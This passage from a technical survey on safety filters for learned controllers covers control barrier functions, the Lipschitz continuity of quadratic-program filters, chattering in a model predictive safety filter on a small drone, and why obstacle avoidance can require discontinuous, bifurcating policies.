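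A gentler filter needs a larger safety margin. If a disturbance can shift the cart by 0.005 per step, the cart can end up as far as 0.005/γ beyond the limit, where the filter's correction balances the disturbance. With γ = 0.5 the overshoot can reach 0.01, so the designer has to set the filter's limit at 0.99. With γ = 0.1 the margin has to be 0.05, whereas the threshold shield needed only 0.005. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, prove a general version of this result for small disturbances in continuous time. The system settles into a slightly enlarged safe set, which grows with the disturbance.

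A test on a real robot suggests how far a filter can fall short of the guarantee that holds for its model. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026), a learned policy running alone violated the robot's constraints 10.04 times per second, mostly by exceeding torque limits. A quadratic program between the policy and the robot reduced this to 0.80 violations per second, or to 1.32 with a different measure of closeness to the policy's command. With an exact model and constraints that always had a solution, the program would have allowed no violations.

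### When the action stops affecting the barrier

For a single barrier and a nominal action of zero, Xu and colleagues solve the program by hand. Let q be the left-hand side of the barrier condition when the action is zero, and let w be the vector of each input's effect on the rate of change of h. If q is positive, the filter does nothing. Otherwise it applies

−q·w/|w|².

The formula fails only where w is zero. If w is nonzero in every state, and the dynamics, α and the derivative of h are locally Lipschitz, then the filtered action is also locally Lipschitz. The theorem assumes no limits on the inputs.

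The cart heading for a wall violates this condition. Its action is an acceleration, and its distance d to the wall changes at the rate −v, where v is its speed toward the wall. The action doesn't appear in this rate, so a barrier equal to d gives the filter nothing to adjust. A better choice is the margin from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, h = d − v²/2, which changes at the rate −v(1 + u). With α(h) = 10h, the condition for a moving cart is

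u ≤ 10h/v − 1.

At 1 meter per second, the allowed acceleration falls gradually from +1 to −1 as the margin shrinks from 0.2 meters to zero, whereas the Hamilton-Jacobi shield made the same change in a single jump at zero. The gradual change uses up to 0.2 meters of track. It becomes steeper as the cart slows down, because its slope with respect to distance is 10/v, which reaches 1,000 at 0.01 meters per second. When the cart stands still at the wall, both h and v are zero, so the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0 and the filter allows full acceleration into the wall. In neighboring states with a small positive speed and no margin, the filter requires full braking. The jump size is therefore still 2, as it was for the original shield, but the jump now occurs at only one state.

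A *high-order* barrier removes the jump at the cost of more space. Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Guaranteed Lipschitz Continuity via Filtered Control Barrier Functions*, describe the construction, which differentiates the constraint until the action appears. The number of differentiations is the constraint's *relative degree*, which is 2 for the distance to the wall. For the cart, one version first requires v ≤ d, and then limits how quickly the difference d − v may fall:

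u ≤ d − 2v.

The action now has the same effect on the condition in every state, and the bound on u has a Lipschitz constant of about 2.2. For speeds up to 1 meter per second, the cart's brakes are always strong enough to satisfy this bound. But at 1 meter per second, the cart has to stay at least 1 meter from the wall instead of 0.5, and it can accelerate at full force only when it is at least 3 meters away instead of 0.7.

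### Several constraints at once

A real machine has to respect several limits at once, and the filter that enforces them can fail to be Lipschitz even if it would be Lipschitz with any one of them alone. A constraint is *active* if the chosen action satisfies it with equality, and its *gradient* is the vector of its coefficients on the inputs. Mestres and colleagues collect *constraint qualifications*, which are conditions on the active constraints that determine how smoothly the action varies with the state. The table gives their results for linear constraints on the action, when the constraints and the nominal policy are twice continuously differentiable in the state and a safe action always exists.

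| Condition at a state | Filtered action nearby |
|---|---|
| The gradients of the active constraints are linearly independent | Locally Lipschitz |
| Some action satisfies every constraint strictly, and there is one input | Locally Lipschitz |
| Some action satisfies every constraint strictly, and there are several inputs | Continuous, but may have no local Lipschitz constant |
| No action satisfies every constraint strictly | May jump or grow without bound |

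*Slater's condition* requires that a strictly feasible action exists. Linear independence of the active gradients is sufficient but not necessary, because listing the same constraint twice makes the gradients dependent without changing the filter. A weaker condition that covers this case requires Slater's condition to hold and every group of active gradients to keep the same rank in nearby states.

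Robinson's counterexample, from 1982, satisfies Slater's condition but has no local Lipschitz constant. The original has four inputs. Agrawal, Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Reformulations of Quadratic Programs for Lipschitz Continuity*, give a version with two. The state is (x₁, x₂), and the filter has to find the action (u₁, u₂) closest to (0, 0) that satisfies

u₁ ≥ 1 and u₁ + x₁u₂ ≥ 1 + x₂.

The action (2 + |x₂|, 0) satisfies both constraints strictly if the state is near the origin. If x₂ is zero, the closest action is (1, 0). If x₁ is positive and x₂ lies between 0 and x₁²/2, both constraints are active and the closest action is (1, x₂/x₁). For small positive s, the states (s, 0) and (s, s²/2) are s²/2 apart and their closest actions are s/2 apart, so the ratio of the distance between actions to the distance between states is 1/s.

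| s | Distance between states | Distance between actions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000005 | 0.0005 | 1,000 |

In the plane of the two inputs, the edges of the constraints are lines that become parallel as x₁ approaches zero. When two lines are nearly parallel, shifting one slightly moves their crossing point a long way. The action is still continuous, but the difference between the actions at two states shrinks only like the square root of the distance between the states, as the difference in arrival times did for the bang-bang cart.

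Some textbooks nevertheless describe such a filter as Lipschitz. Mestres and colleagues trace the contradiction to two uses of the word. A function is *point-Lipschitz* at a state if the ratio stays bounded for pairs of states that include it. Robinson's filter has this property at the origin. In the two-input version, the ratio never exceeds 1 for pairs that include the origin, but it reaches 1/s for some pairs that don't. The error recursion compares the model's state with the real one, and both can be anywhere, so it requires a bound that holds for any pair of states.

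With one input, each constraint is an upper or lower limit on a number, so two constraints can't be nearly parallel without being exactly parallel. If the nominal action is outside the allowed interval, the filter moves it to the nearest end. Even with a wall on each side and a speed limit, the cart's filter would therefore be locally Lipschitz wherever a strictly feasible action exists.

In continuous time, losing the Lipschitz constant can invalidate the safety proof as well as the transfer bound. The usual proof checks that h never decreases at the edge of the safe set, but it also needs the equations of motion to have only one solution from each starting state. A Lipschitz controller ensures this. Mestres and colleagues give an example of the proof failing without it, in which x₁ increases at the rate 1/2 and x₂ at a rate equal to the last input in Robinson's filter. The safe states are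 those with x₂ ≤ 0, and the rate of change of x₂ is zero in all of them, so the check at the edge succeeds. But while one solution from the origin stays at x₂ = 0, another has x₂ = t²/8 after t seconds and so leaves the safe set immediately.

The same system magnifies model error. Two runs that start at (0.001, 0) and (0.001, 0.0000005) are about 0.125 apart after one second, so the gap between them grows by a factor of about 250,000, even though the action is continuous throughout. The example is artificial, since the last input drives x₂ away from the safe set and nothing pushes it back.

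The safety proof is complete if the filter also acts outside the safe set. If the controller is continuous and satisfies the barrier condition in an open region containing the whole safe set, every solution that starts safe stays safe, even if several solutions start from the same state. This is because h is negative just beyond the limit, where the condition forces it to rise. The cart's filter satisfies the condition there because its action is negative beyond 1. The proof is simpler in discrete time. If h(x) is nonnegative and h(x') ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x), then h is also nonnegative at the next step, however irregular the controller is.

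Without Slater's condition, the filter can even be discontinuous. Mestres and colleagues give the example of a nominal action of 2 and the constraint x·u ≤ 0. The filter applies 2 when x ≤ 0 and 0 when x is positive. At x = 0 every action satisfies the constraint, much as in the example of the cart standing at the wall. In another of their examples, the input has almost no effect on the constraint near one state, so the filter outputs an action of about 10,000 at a distance of 0.01 from that state, and larger ones closer in. Real motors could not deliver such actions. If the action jumps but stays bounded, Filippov solutions can still exist, and a separate condition near the boundary can keep them safe.

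A designer can look for such states in advance. For linear constraints, a small linear program can test Slater's condition at any state without computing the filter's action. The test finds the states where the action might jump, but it would not have detected the problem in Robinson's example.

### Repairs and their costs

Agrawal and colleagues restore the Lipschitz constant by shrinking the set of allowed actions. The designer supplies a safe action for every state, and this action must be a bounded Lipschitz function of the state. The filter measures the distance from the safe action to the nearest constraint and allows only actions within a ball of that radius. It then moves from the safe action toward the nominal one until it reaches either the nominal action or the edge of the ball. The new problem is a *second-order cone program*, but these steps give its solution directly, so the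 computer needs no optimization routine.

The ball's center and radius change gradually with the state, even where two constraints become parallel. If L_n is the Lipschitz constant of the nominal policy, L_s that of the safe action and L_r that of the radius, the filtered policy has a constant of at most

L_n + 2L_s + L_r.

For the two-input version of Robinson's example, with (2 + |x₂|, 0) as the safe action, the ratio for the two states in the table becomes 1 for every s. If both state variables stay between −2 and 2, the formula gives a constant of about 8.4, although the steepest slope is only about 1.5. A designer can use this constant in the error recursion because it is a certified value of L_π, which a smoothness penalty in training does not provide.

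The correction is no longer the smallest possible. In the state (1, 0), the original filter returns (1, 0) and the new one returns about (1.29, 0). If the safe action lies close to a constraint, the ball is small and the nominal policy has little influence. Where no action is strictly feasible, the radius is zero and the nominal policy has no influence. The method also requires a Lipschitz nominal policy, which excludes bang-bang control. Agrawal and colleagues propose a larger allowed set made of overlapping balls, but it is an open question whether this set preserves the Lipschitz property.

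The filtered barrier functions of Liu and colleagues limit how fast the action changes over time. The program computes an auxiliary input ν instead of the action u, and a low-pass filter moves u toward ν at the rate (ν − u)/τ, where a larger τ means a slower response. Further constraints keep the action within its limits and cap its rate of change. In their simulation of a wheeled robot, one setting limited the angular velocity to between −5 and 5 and its change to at most 10 per second.

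A rate limit makes the action Lipschitz in time, but the error recursion needs it to be Lipschitz in the state. The action now also depends on past actions, so two robots with the same position and velocity can act differently. Suppose a device limited the rate of change of the threshold shield's commands to 10 per second, and two carts started with an action of zero just on either side of the threshold. After 0.1 seconds, one would be moving forward at full speed and the other backward, and they would be about 0.1 apart, however close they had started. Without the device, they would be about 0.2 apart. The rate limit protects the motors and delays the separation, but a small model error can still lead to a large separation.

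The guarantee of Liu and colleagues also assumes that ν can always satisfy all the constraints together, and their safety theorem requires ν to be Lipschitz. But ν comes from a quadratic program, so it may not be Lipschitz, which is the same problem the method was meant to solve for u. Designers usually tune the parameters by hand. In the simulation, the robot's action while passing a circular obstacle was smoother than under an ordinary high-order barrier. Penalizing changes in the action did little to smooth it, and the program had a solution when the robot started at an angle of 30 degrees but not at 15 degrees.

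A filter can also confine its effects to part of the state space. Schneeberger, Mastellone and Dörfler (2024), in *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions*, design one that leaves an existing controller unchanged in a nominal region, which the system never leaves under that controller. A transfer bound for the existing controller remains valid as long as the real system also stays in this region. Outside the region, the filter brings the system back in finite time. They choose regular constraints so that the solutions are Lipschitz and the action doesn't chatter. The method requires polynomial dynamics that are linear in the action, and the designer has to find the barrier functions by optimization. They demonstrate it on a simulated power converter.

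*POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) builds the correction into the learned policy, so the machine runs without a filter. The safety constraint is a single linear limit on the state. The method surrounds the unsafe set with a buffer and forces the neural network to be affine there, meaning its output is a constant plus a linear function of the state. The policy must stop the constrained quantity from rising anywhere in the buffer.

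The affine form reduces this requirement to a check at the buffer's corners. Let ε be the largest error of an affine approximation to the quantity's rate of change in the buffer. If the rate is at most −2ε at every corner, the approximate rate is at most −ε at the corners. Any other state in the buffer is a weighted average of corners, so the approximate rate is at most −ε there too, and the true rate is at most zero. The check requires only a simulator that can evaluate the dynamics and a numerical estimate of ε that is no smaller than its true value. If the real rate can exceed the simulated one by up to δ, the simulated rate at the corners must be at most −2ε − δ, a margin that doesn't involve L_π.

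The machine can't use the space inside the buffer. If the cart's buffer ran from 0.9 to 1, the policy would have to stop the cart at 0.9, whereas the barrier filter lets it approach 1. The network is continuous, so L_π is finite, but the method doesn't limit how abruptly the action changes just outside the buffer. The proof also assumes deterministic dynamics and a constraint of relative degree 1, and training has to converge to a policy that passes the corner check. In simulations with a seven-jointed robot arm, Bouvier and colleagues report fewer violations and higher rewards than with the methods they compared it with. Their follow-up, *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (2024), extends the guarantee to constraints of higher relative degree, such as the cart's distance from the wall, by using the affine region to slow the machine before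 it reaches the limit.

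## Chattering of a predictive safety filter on a small drone

A barrier function can be hard to find for a machine with many limits. A *model predictive safety filter* doesn't need one, because it plans a new safe trajectory at every time step. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) reports tests of such a filter on a small drone. Near a limit, the drone swung back and forth by an average of 16.3 centimeters. Changing what the filter minimizes reduced the swing to 3.6 centimeters, and the safety proof still held.

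### Planning many inputs and correcting one

At each step, the nominal controller proposes an input and the filter looks for a sequence of H inputs that keeps the predicted states within their limits. The predicted states must end in a *terminal set*, an invariant set in which a known controller can keep the system from then on. To allow for model error, the filter predicts the set of all states the real system could reach at each step if the model's one-step error stays below an assumed bound. Every state in these sets must respect the limits.

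Usually many sequences qualify. The standard filter chooses one whose first input is as close as possible to the proposed input, applies that input and plans again at the next step. If a valid plan can start with the proposed input, the filter leaves that input unchanged. Unlike Bastani's shield, which tests a single backup controller and replaces the whole action, the predictive filter can make a partial correction, but it has to solve an optimization problem at every step.

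The standard objective penalizes only the first correction, so the plan may contain later corrections of any size. If the nominal controller keeps pushing toward a limit, the filter lets it continue until few valid plans remain, and then must make a large correction. That correction can drive the drone back to where the proposed inputs are valid again, and the cycle repeats.

### Counting future corrections

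Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues replaced the standard objective with a sum over the next M steps,

w(0)·|p₀ − u₀|² + w(1)·|p₁ − u₁|² + … + w(M−1)·|p_(M−1) − u_(M−1)|²,

where p_j is the input they expect the nominal controller to propose j steps ahead, u_j is the planned input and the weight w(j) is 0.85^j. With M = 1 this is the standard filter. Squaring makes several small corrections cheaper than one large one. Ignoring the weights, a single correction of 0.4 costs 0.16, while four corrections of 0.1 cost 0.04 in total.

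The filter predicts the proposals by simulating the nominal controller on the model for M steps. This works for a neural network but not for a human pilot, because the filter can't query a pilot's future inputs. The simulation also leaves out the filter's own corrections, so its predictions are least accurate near a limit, where the filter intervenes.

The filter was first tested in simulation on a cart with a pole and on quadrotors moving in two and three dimensions. The paper gives results for the cart, which had to follow a moving target while keeping the pole within 9.2 degrees of vertical, and reports similar conclusions for the quadrotors. The nominal controllers were a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard linear feedback controller, and two policies trained by PPO and SAC. Each controller started from ten states. Compared with the standard filter, the new objective reduced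 the rate of change of the input by up to 73 percent and the largest correction by up to 52 percent. The tests used only starting states from which the standard filter had already respected the limits, which restricts what they can show about safety.

The real drone was a Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized quadrotor. An LQR steered it toward points 1.5 meters to either side of its starting point, while the filter had to keep it within 0.75 meters of the start and below 0.5 meters per second. The filter ran 25 times per second, planned ten steps ahead, and sent a target position to the drone's own flight controller. The table gives averages over five flights per filter. The last column is for a standard filter with an added penalty on changes in the input.

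| Measure | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 5 | M = 10 | M = 1 with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of change of the input | 30.26 | 23.21 | 13.69 | 6.18 | 15.86 |
| Total size of corrections (m) | 2.96 | 2.89 | 2.51 | 2.03 | 2.67 |
| Largest correction (m) | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Corrected steps, out of 497 | 76 | 81 | 175 | 194 | 299 |

Earlier work had described chattering only in words, so Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues introduced these four measures. The first two are square roots of sums of squares over the whole flight, and a step counts as corrected if the correction exceeds 10 percent of the applied input. Their paper also reports a rate of change of 2.59 for the unfiltered LQR. This is hard to reconcile with their definition, under which a target position that followed the reference would score about 15. Comparisons among the filters are therefore more reliable than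 comparisons with the unfiltered LQR.

With M = 10 the filter intervened more than twice as often, but the typical correction fell from about 0.34 to 0.15 meters. M = 2 may have helped so little on the drone because two steps cover only 0.08 seconds, while a swing of 16.3 centimeters takes at least 0.33 seconds at the speed limit. Ten steps cover 0.4 seconds. In simulation, the longer sum also increased the time needed to solve the problem, by about 7 percent with M = 2 and 60 percent with M = 10.

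### Why the safety proof survives

A predictive filter is *recursively feasible* if the existence of a valid plan at one step guarantees that one exists at the next. Suppose the filter has a valid plan of ten inputs and applies the first. The other nine still lead to the terminal set, and one input from the terminal controller keeps the system there, so these ten inputs form a new valid plan. This holds for all errors within the assumed bound because the original plan already allowed for them.

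The proof of recursive feasibility does not depend on the objective, which only determines which valid plan the filter chooses. Whether a valid plan exists depends on the limits, the terminal set and the error bound. In practice the computer must also find the plan in time, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists a fallback for failed optimization among the requirements for a safety filter.

### When overrides invalidate the error bound

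The proof depends on the error bound, which Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured instead of deriving. They flew the drone along smooth sinusoidal paths with various frequencies and amplitudes, fitted a linear model and took the largest one-step prediction error as the bound. This error, which combines position in meters and velocity in meters per second, was 0.0449, compared with 0.0014 for the simulated cart. The bound covers only conditions like those in the test flights. They warn that rapid input changes near a limit may fall outside these conditions, so the real error may exceed the bound and the drone may violate the limits.

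This can happen to the cart from the first threshold example if its motor carries out each command one step late and the model omits the delay. Suppose an engineer changes the command by at most 0.05 per step during identification. The model's error then never exceeds 0.005, and the shield's threshold of 0.895 seems to leave enough margin. But when the shield reverses the command from +1 to −1, the error is 0.2, forty times the measured bound. A cart already advancing moves from 0.894 to 0.994, where the shield commands −1. The cart still carries out the earlier +1 and ends at 1.094, beyond the limit of 1.

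In this example, the controller affects both the model error ε and its own Lipschitz constant L_π, which the error recursion treats as separate numbers. Abrupt overrides make L_π large or infinite. They also raise ε, because the delays that the model omits matter more when commands change abruptly. A bound on ε from gentle test inputs is therefore unsafe to reuse after adding a shield. Measuring ε again with the shield running would be better, although widening the margin changes when the shield intervenes and so changes the inputs again.

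The drone's model has only two state variables, position and velocity. It leaves out the drone's tilt and the internal state of its flight controller, which both depend on recent commands, so the same position, velocity and target can lead to different next states. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues don't report the model error during the chattering flights, so their experiment doesn't show whether it exceeded 0.0449.

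*Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) makes a related criticism of filters that certify an acceleration and leave a separate controller to produce it. The certificate then applies to the simplified model, not to the quadrotor in flight. The paper's filter includes the full dynamics and corrects thrust and torques directly. With this filter, the quadrotor had no collisions in 300 simulated environments or in hardware flights, and each calculation finished within the 4 milliseconds available on board.

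A filter can override abruptly without exhausting the margin. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026), a professional driver tried to steer a full-size electric car out of a marked corridor. Near the edge, the filter often reversed the driver's steering command instead of reducing it. The car stayed inside even when the filter used somewhat inaccurate values for tire grip. In simulation, failures began at the next larger errors, which the researchers did not test on the real car.

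### Steep filters and slow responses

A continuous controller can still chatter. The barrier filter from the previous section, u = min(1, 10γ(1 − x)), is continuous for every γ. With γ = 1 and no delay, it brings the cart to the limit and holds it there, but if commands take effect one step late, the cart swings between 0.9 and 1.1 forever. With the same delay, the cart passes the limit by about 0.05 before settling when γ = 0.5, and doesn't overshoot when γ is 0.25 or less. By contrast, the bang-bang policy for the double integrator has a jump of size 2 but switches only once per trip when the model is exact.

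The drone's filter was probably continuous where it operated. It used a linear model with one input. If its limits and terminal set are convex, the allowed inputs form an interval whose ends vary continuously with the state inside the region where a plan exists. But the interval can shift a lot with a small change in state. When the speed limit at the next step determines the highest allowed target, an extra 0.01 meters per second lowers that target by 3 centimeters. A velocity error of 0.0449 meters per second would shift it by 13 centimeters, about half the greatest distance at which the filter may place the target.

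The time between samples matters for the same reason. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2024), in *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions*, derive how often a computer must update a barrier filter designed for continuous time. Between updates the machine moves while the input stays fixed, so the input becomes outdated. Let the barrier condition use α(h) = c·h, let d be the margin in h, M_h the largest effect of the input on the rate of change of h, and V the highest speed at which the state can change. The sampling time can then be at most

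c·d/(L_π·M_h·V),

and their exact bound is slightly stricter. A filter that is ten times as steep must run about ten times as often.

In their simulation of a double integrator, a filter with one barrier chattered so strongly that no margin satisfied the bound, even at 10,000 updates per second. In some states, as with the cart standing still at the wall, the input had no effect on the barrier, so the filter let any input through for a whole sampling period. Two overlapping barriers, chosen so that the input always affects at least one of them, removed the chattering and needed margins of only 0.0002 and 0.0007. On a real quadrotor with 60 updates per second, the single barrier caused oscillation and violations, while the pair kept the drone safe. The theory requires much faster updates than this, since the simulated pair had already lost its guarantee at 100 updates per second, although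 it behaved much as before.

*A Predictive and Sampled-Data Barrier Method for Safe and Efficient Quadrotor Control* (Gao, Shangguan and colleagues, 2025) adds terms to the barrier condition that keep it valid between samples, and tests this in simulation. Delays in the machine itself need a different correction. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) corrects for them by predicting the state the system will be in when an input takes effect. In a simulated cruise control, this worked even with a 50 percent error in the estimated delay.

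In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) found that a simulated quadrotor began to respond to a velocity command only after 0.24 seconds and then approached the commanded velocity with a lag of 0.5 seconds. At 1.36 meters per second, it would travel about a meter after a command to stop, so the stopping guarantee of its learned safety layer didn't apply. A separate shield without a formal guarantee reduced crashes from 72.2 to 22.2 percent of 180 missions, but timeouts rose from 2.8 to 23.3 percent. In a pilot test of an earlier version, 10 of the 11 crashes happened while the shield was in control.

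A designer can also make the filter less steep. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) turn a convex invariant set, such as the set of states from which a predictive filter can find a plan, into a barrier function. A single parameter s then has the role of γ. They tested the method on an electric motor that needs a new input every 150 microseconds. They solved the optimization problem in advance, so the motor's computer only had to choose among 127 linear formulas, which took at most 28 microseconds. Lower values of s made the response smoother, as the theory predicts. However, the method requires linear dynamics, and the motor has only two state variables.

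Planning further ahead can add delay. *Shield-Loco* (2026) applied a predictive filter to the foot placements of a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot. Planning eight steps ahead instead of six made the filter's interventions less aggressive but doubled the calculation time from about 200 to 400 milliseconds. The robot could tolerate this because a separate controller kept it balanced in the meantime.

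### Penalties, hysteresis and dwell times

Penalizing changes in the input is the usual way to smooth predictive control. On the Crazyflie, the penalty halved the input's rate of change, but the filter corrected 299 of 497 steps because the penalty applies even when the proposed inputs are safe. In simulation, the penalty made a cart deviate clearly from a fast but safe path, whereas the standard and multi-step filters did not intervene.

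Smoothing the input without accounting for the resulting lag can make the system unsafe. In a simulation in *The Space-Time Transform* (2026), a smoothing filter outside the safety constraint eliminated chattering, but none of the runs stayed safe. Adding a spatial buffer to the constraint instead kept every run safe but left extreme chattering.

*Hysteresis* uses different thresholds for switching an override on and off. Suppose the threshold shield takes over when the undisturbed cart reaches 0.9 but returns control only below 0.7. A cart that used to alternate between 0.85 and 0.95 now moves between 0.65 and 0.95. The override switches on or off every three steps instead of every step, but the cart's average position falls from 0.9 to 0.8. The jump size is still 2, and the action now depends on the cart's history as well as its position. Two carts that start at 0.900 and 0.899 separate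 by about 0.2 for three steps at a time instead of one.

In continuous time, hysteresis also guarantees a minimum time between switches. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves this for a switch that changes to one mode when a score rises to h and to the other when it falls to −h. The score must change by 2h between switches, which takes at least 2h/r if it can't change faster than a rate r.

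A designer can also impose such an interval directly, as a *minimum dwell time*, but it must not delay the safety override. If the shield had to wait one more step after the cart reached 0.95, the cart would end at 1.05. The rule in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by delaying only the return to the nominal controller. The machine then spends longer under the backup, which may be slower at the task. If neither controller is a trusted backup, the delay can be harmful. *Gain-Scheduling Data-Enabled Predictive Control for Nonlinear Systems with Linearized Operating Regions* (2025), which switches between models fitted to different operating regions, notes that the designer must keep the dwell time short or analyze stability again.

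Training can also reduce how much the nominal controller pushes toward the limit. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) trained policies with a predictive filter in place and penalized them for the corrections it made. On a Crazyflie flying a figure eight, the input's rate of change fell from 237 for an ordinary policy to 154 with the strongest penalty, and the return rose from 264 to 306. A policy trained without the filter under a different setting did at least as well on both measures, with a rate of change of 144 and a return of 312. But it violated the limits in 14.3 percent of training, compared with 2.7 percent for the policy trained with the filter and the strongest penalty.

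## Steering around an obstacle, where a continuous policy fails

Smoothing a controller helps only if some smooth controller is safe. If a car is heading for an obstacle in the middle of the road and must pass it on the left or the right, there may be no safe smooth controller. In *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) call the necessary jump between left and right *policy bifurcation*, and they train a policy to make this jump.

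### Why some car must hit the obstacle

Suppose a car drives at constant speed and will reach the obstacle in 2 seconds. Its steering sets a sideways speed u between −1 (left) and +1 (right) meter per second. The car clears the obstacle if it is at least 1 meter from the center line when it gets there. If the controller sets the steering once and holds it, a car on the center line needs a sideways speed of at least u_min = 0.5 meters per second in either direction.

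A natural steering law steers right when the car is in the right half of the road and left when it is in the left half. If the law is continuous, it must steer straight ahead somewhere in between, and a car that starts there hits the obstacle. If the law changes from −u_min to +u_min over a band of width w, its average slope across the band is 2u_min/w, so L_π is at least that large. A band 1 centimeter wide requires a slope of 100, and some cars that start inside it still collide.

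A car that keeps adjusting its steering can manage with a gentler slope, because its offset from the center line grows on the way. Let the law be u = k·y, capped at −1 and +1, where y is the current offset. Solving the equation of motion gives the width of the band of starts that end in a collision:

| Slope k | Width of the colliding band |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cm |
| 2 | 5 cm |
| 5 | 1 mm |
| 10 | 0.003 mm |

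If a Lipschitz policy steers the car left of the obstacle from some starting offsets and right of it from others, there is always a band of starting offsets in between from which the car hits the obstacle. This is because the car's offset at the obstacle depends continuously on its starting offset.

Cars that start at the two edges of the band pass the obstacle 2 meters apart. For k = 5, that is about 2,000 times the distance between them at the start, so a policy that collides less often also has a larger closed-loop Lipschitz constant over the approach. Unlike the barrier filter, the steering pushes neighboring runs apart, so the worst case actually occurs.

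A control law that jumps from −1 to +1 at the center line gets every car past the obstacle with at least 1 meter to spare. A crosswind that pushes the car sideways at up to 0.5 meters per second would not cause a collision. But two cars that start a millimeter apart on either side of the line pass the obstacle 4 meters apart. A real car would therefore still avoid the obstacle, as the model does, but its path may be far from the model's.

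### Loops that cannot shrink

Zou and colleagues generalize the argument with two definitions. The *reachable tuple* is the set of all state-time pairs the system can reach from its permitted starting states within time T. A set is *contractible*, in their sense, if every closed loop in it can shrink to a point without passing through an unsafe state. A loop around an obstacle can't, because it would have to pass through the obstacle.

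Their central lemma assumes that the dynamics and the policy are Lipschitz, that every run stays safe and ends in the goal set at time T, and that the goal set is contractible. The reachable tuple must then be contractible too. To prove this, they take any loop in the tuple and let each point follow the policy until time T. The loop stays unbroken because runs depend continuously on their starting points, and it avoids the obstacle because every run is safe. At time T it lies in the goal set, where it can shrink to a point.

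A policy that passes the obstacle on the left in some runs and on the right in others creates a loop that breaks this rule. The loop follows a left-hand run to the goal set, crosses the goal set, follows a right-hand run backward, and closes through the starting states. By Theorem 1, if the best solution contains such a loop, no continuous policy can achieve it. A continuous policy may still be safe if it always passes on the same side, but some cars will then take a longer route.

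Theorem 2 rules out every safe continuous policy that reaches the goal, but only if the starting states surround the obstacle, as when a robot may start anywhere around a pillar. The paper's abstract makes the broader claim that a feasible policy must bifurcate whenever the obstacle-free space has such a hole.

For the car in the example, always steering fully right is safe from any start no more than 1 meter left of the center line, and this policy has an L_π of zero. But a car that starts 1.5 meters to either side of the line can't cross to the other side in time. If the car can start at either of these points or anywhere between them, every continuous policy causes a collision from at least one of these starts, even though they don't surround anything.

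Zou and colleagues say they are the first to identify this mechanism in reinforcement learning, but control theorists already knew of the underlying obstruction. Sontag's *Stability and Stabilization* illustrates it with a dog that must go around a rectangle to reach a cat. By a theorem of Milnor's, the states from which a continuous policy reaches a stable resting point must form a region that can be smoothly deformed into the whole plane. A plane with a rectangle missing can't be deformed this way, so the dog must make a discontinuous decision somewhere.

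### Training a policy to jump

MUPO, the algorithm of Zou and colleagues, trains a network that outputs two normal distributions over actions and a probability for each. In operation, the policy applies the mean of the more probable distribution, an argmax rule like the one for aircraft advisories. Training caps the network's Lipschitz constant at 1, so each mean changes gradually, and the action jumps when the policy switches from one mean to the other. The error recursion therefore still applies with a small L_π as long as the policy selects the same distribution in the model and on the real car.

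Policies trained in the usual way tend to settle on one route. MUPO counters this by adding a training term that rewards covering all the good actions. The term's weight falls from 1 to 0 during training. The reward penalizes collisions, but there is no proof that the trained policy avoids them.

Zou and colleagues compared MUPO with two algorithms that train continuous policies, SAC and DSAC, on two simulated driving tasks. In one, the car had to get around a stationary obstacle. In the other, a vehicle approached from the left, and the car had to either accelerate and pass first or slow down and yield. MUPO and DSAC earned similar returns, higher than SAC's, and both seemed to satisfy the safety constraints when tested from random starts.

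The two policies behaved differently when the researchers started the car 1 centimeter left of the center line, on it, and 1 centimeter right of it. The MUPO policy switched sides abruptly, while the DSAC policy changed its steering gradually and violated the constraint near the center. The researchers report that the deviations involved are smaller than a centimeter but give no violation rates. Random testing can easily miss such a narrow band of starting positions. If the band is 1 centimeter wide and the starts are spread evenly over 2 meters, 100 random tests have a 61 percent chance of missing it.

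They also tested both kinds of policy on a real mobile robot, the Geekplus M200, which drove toward a square obstacle at 0.3 meters per second. The continuous policy steered the robot around the obstacle when it started to one side, but hit the obstacle when it started in the center. The bifurcated policy avoided the obstacle from every start they tried. They don't state the number of trials, and they didn't test the obvious alternative, a continuous policy that always passes on the same side, to which Theorem 2 doesn't apply.

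### A car that can stop may get stuck

If the car can brake, a continuous policy can avoid the collision by stopping in front of the obstacle, but then the car doesn't reach its goal.

*Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (De Sa and Ames, 2026) shows when such standstill points are unavoidable. The result uses the *Euler characteristic*, a number that depends only on a set's overall shape. A flat room with n separate obstacles has an Euler characteristic of 1 − n. If a bounded safe set with a smooth boundary has a nonzero Euler characteristic, any continuous motion that never leaves the set must have a point where it stops.

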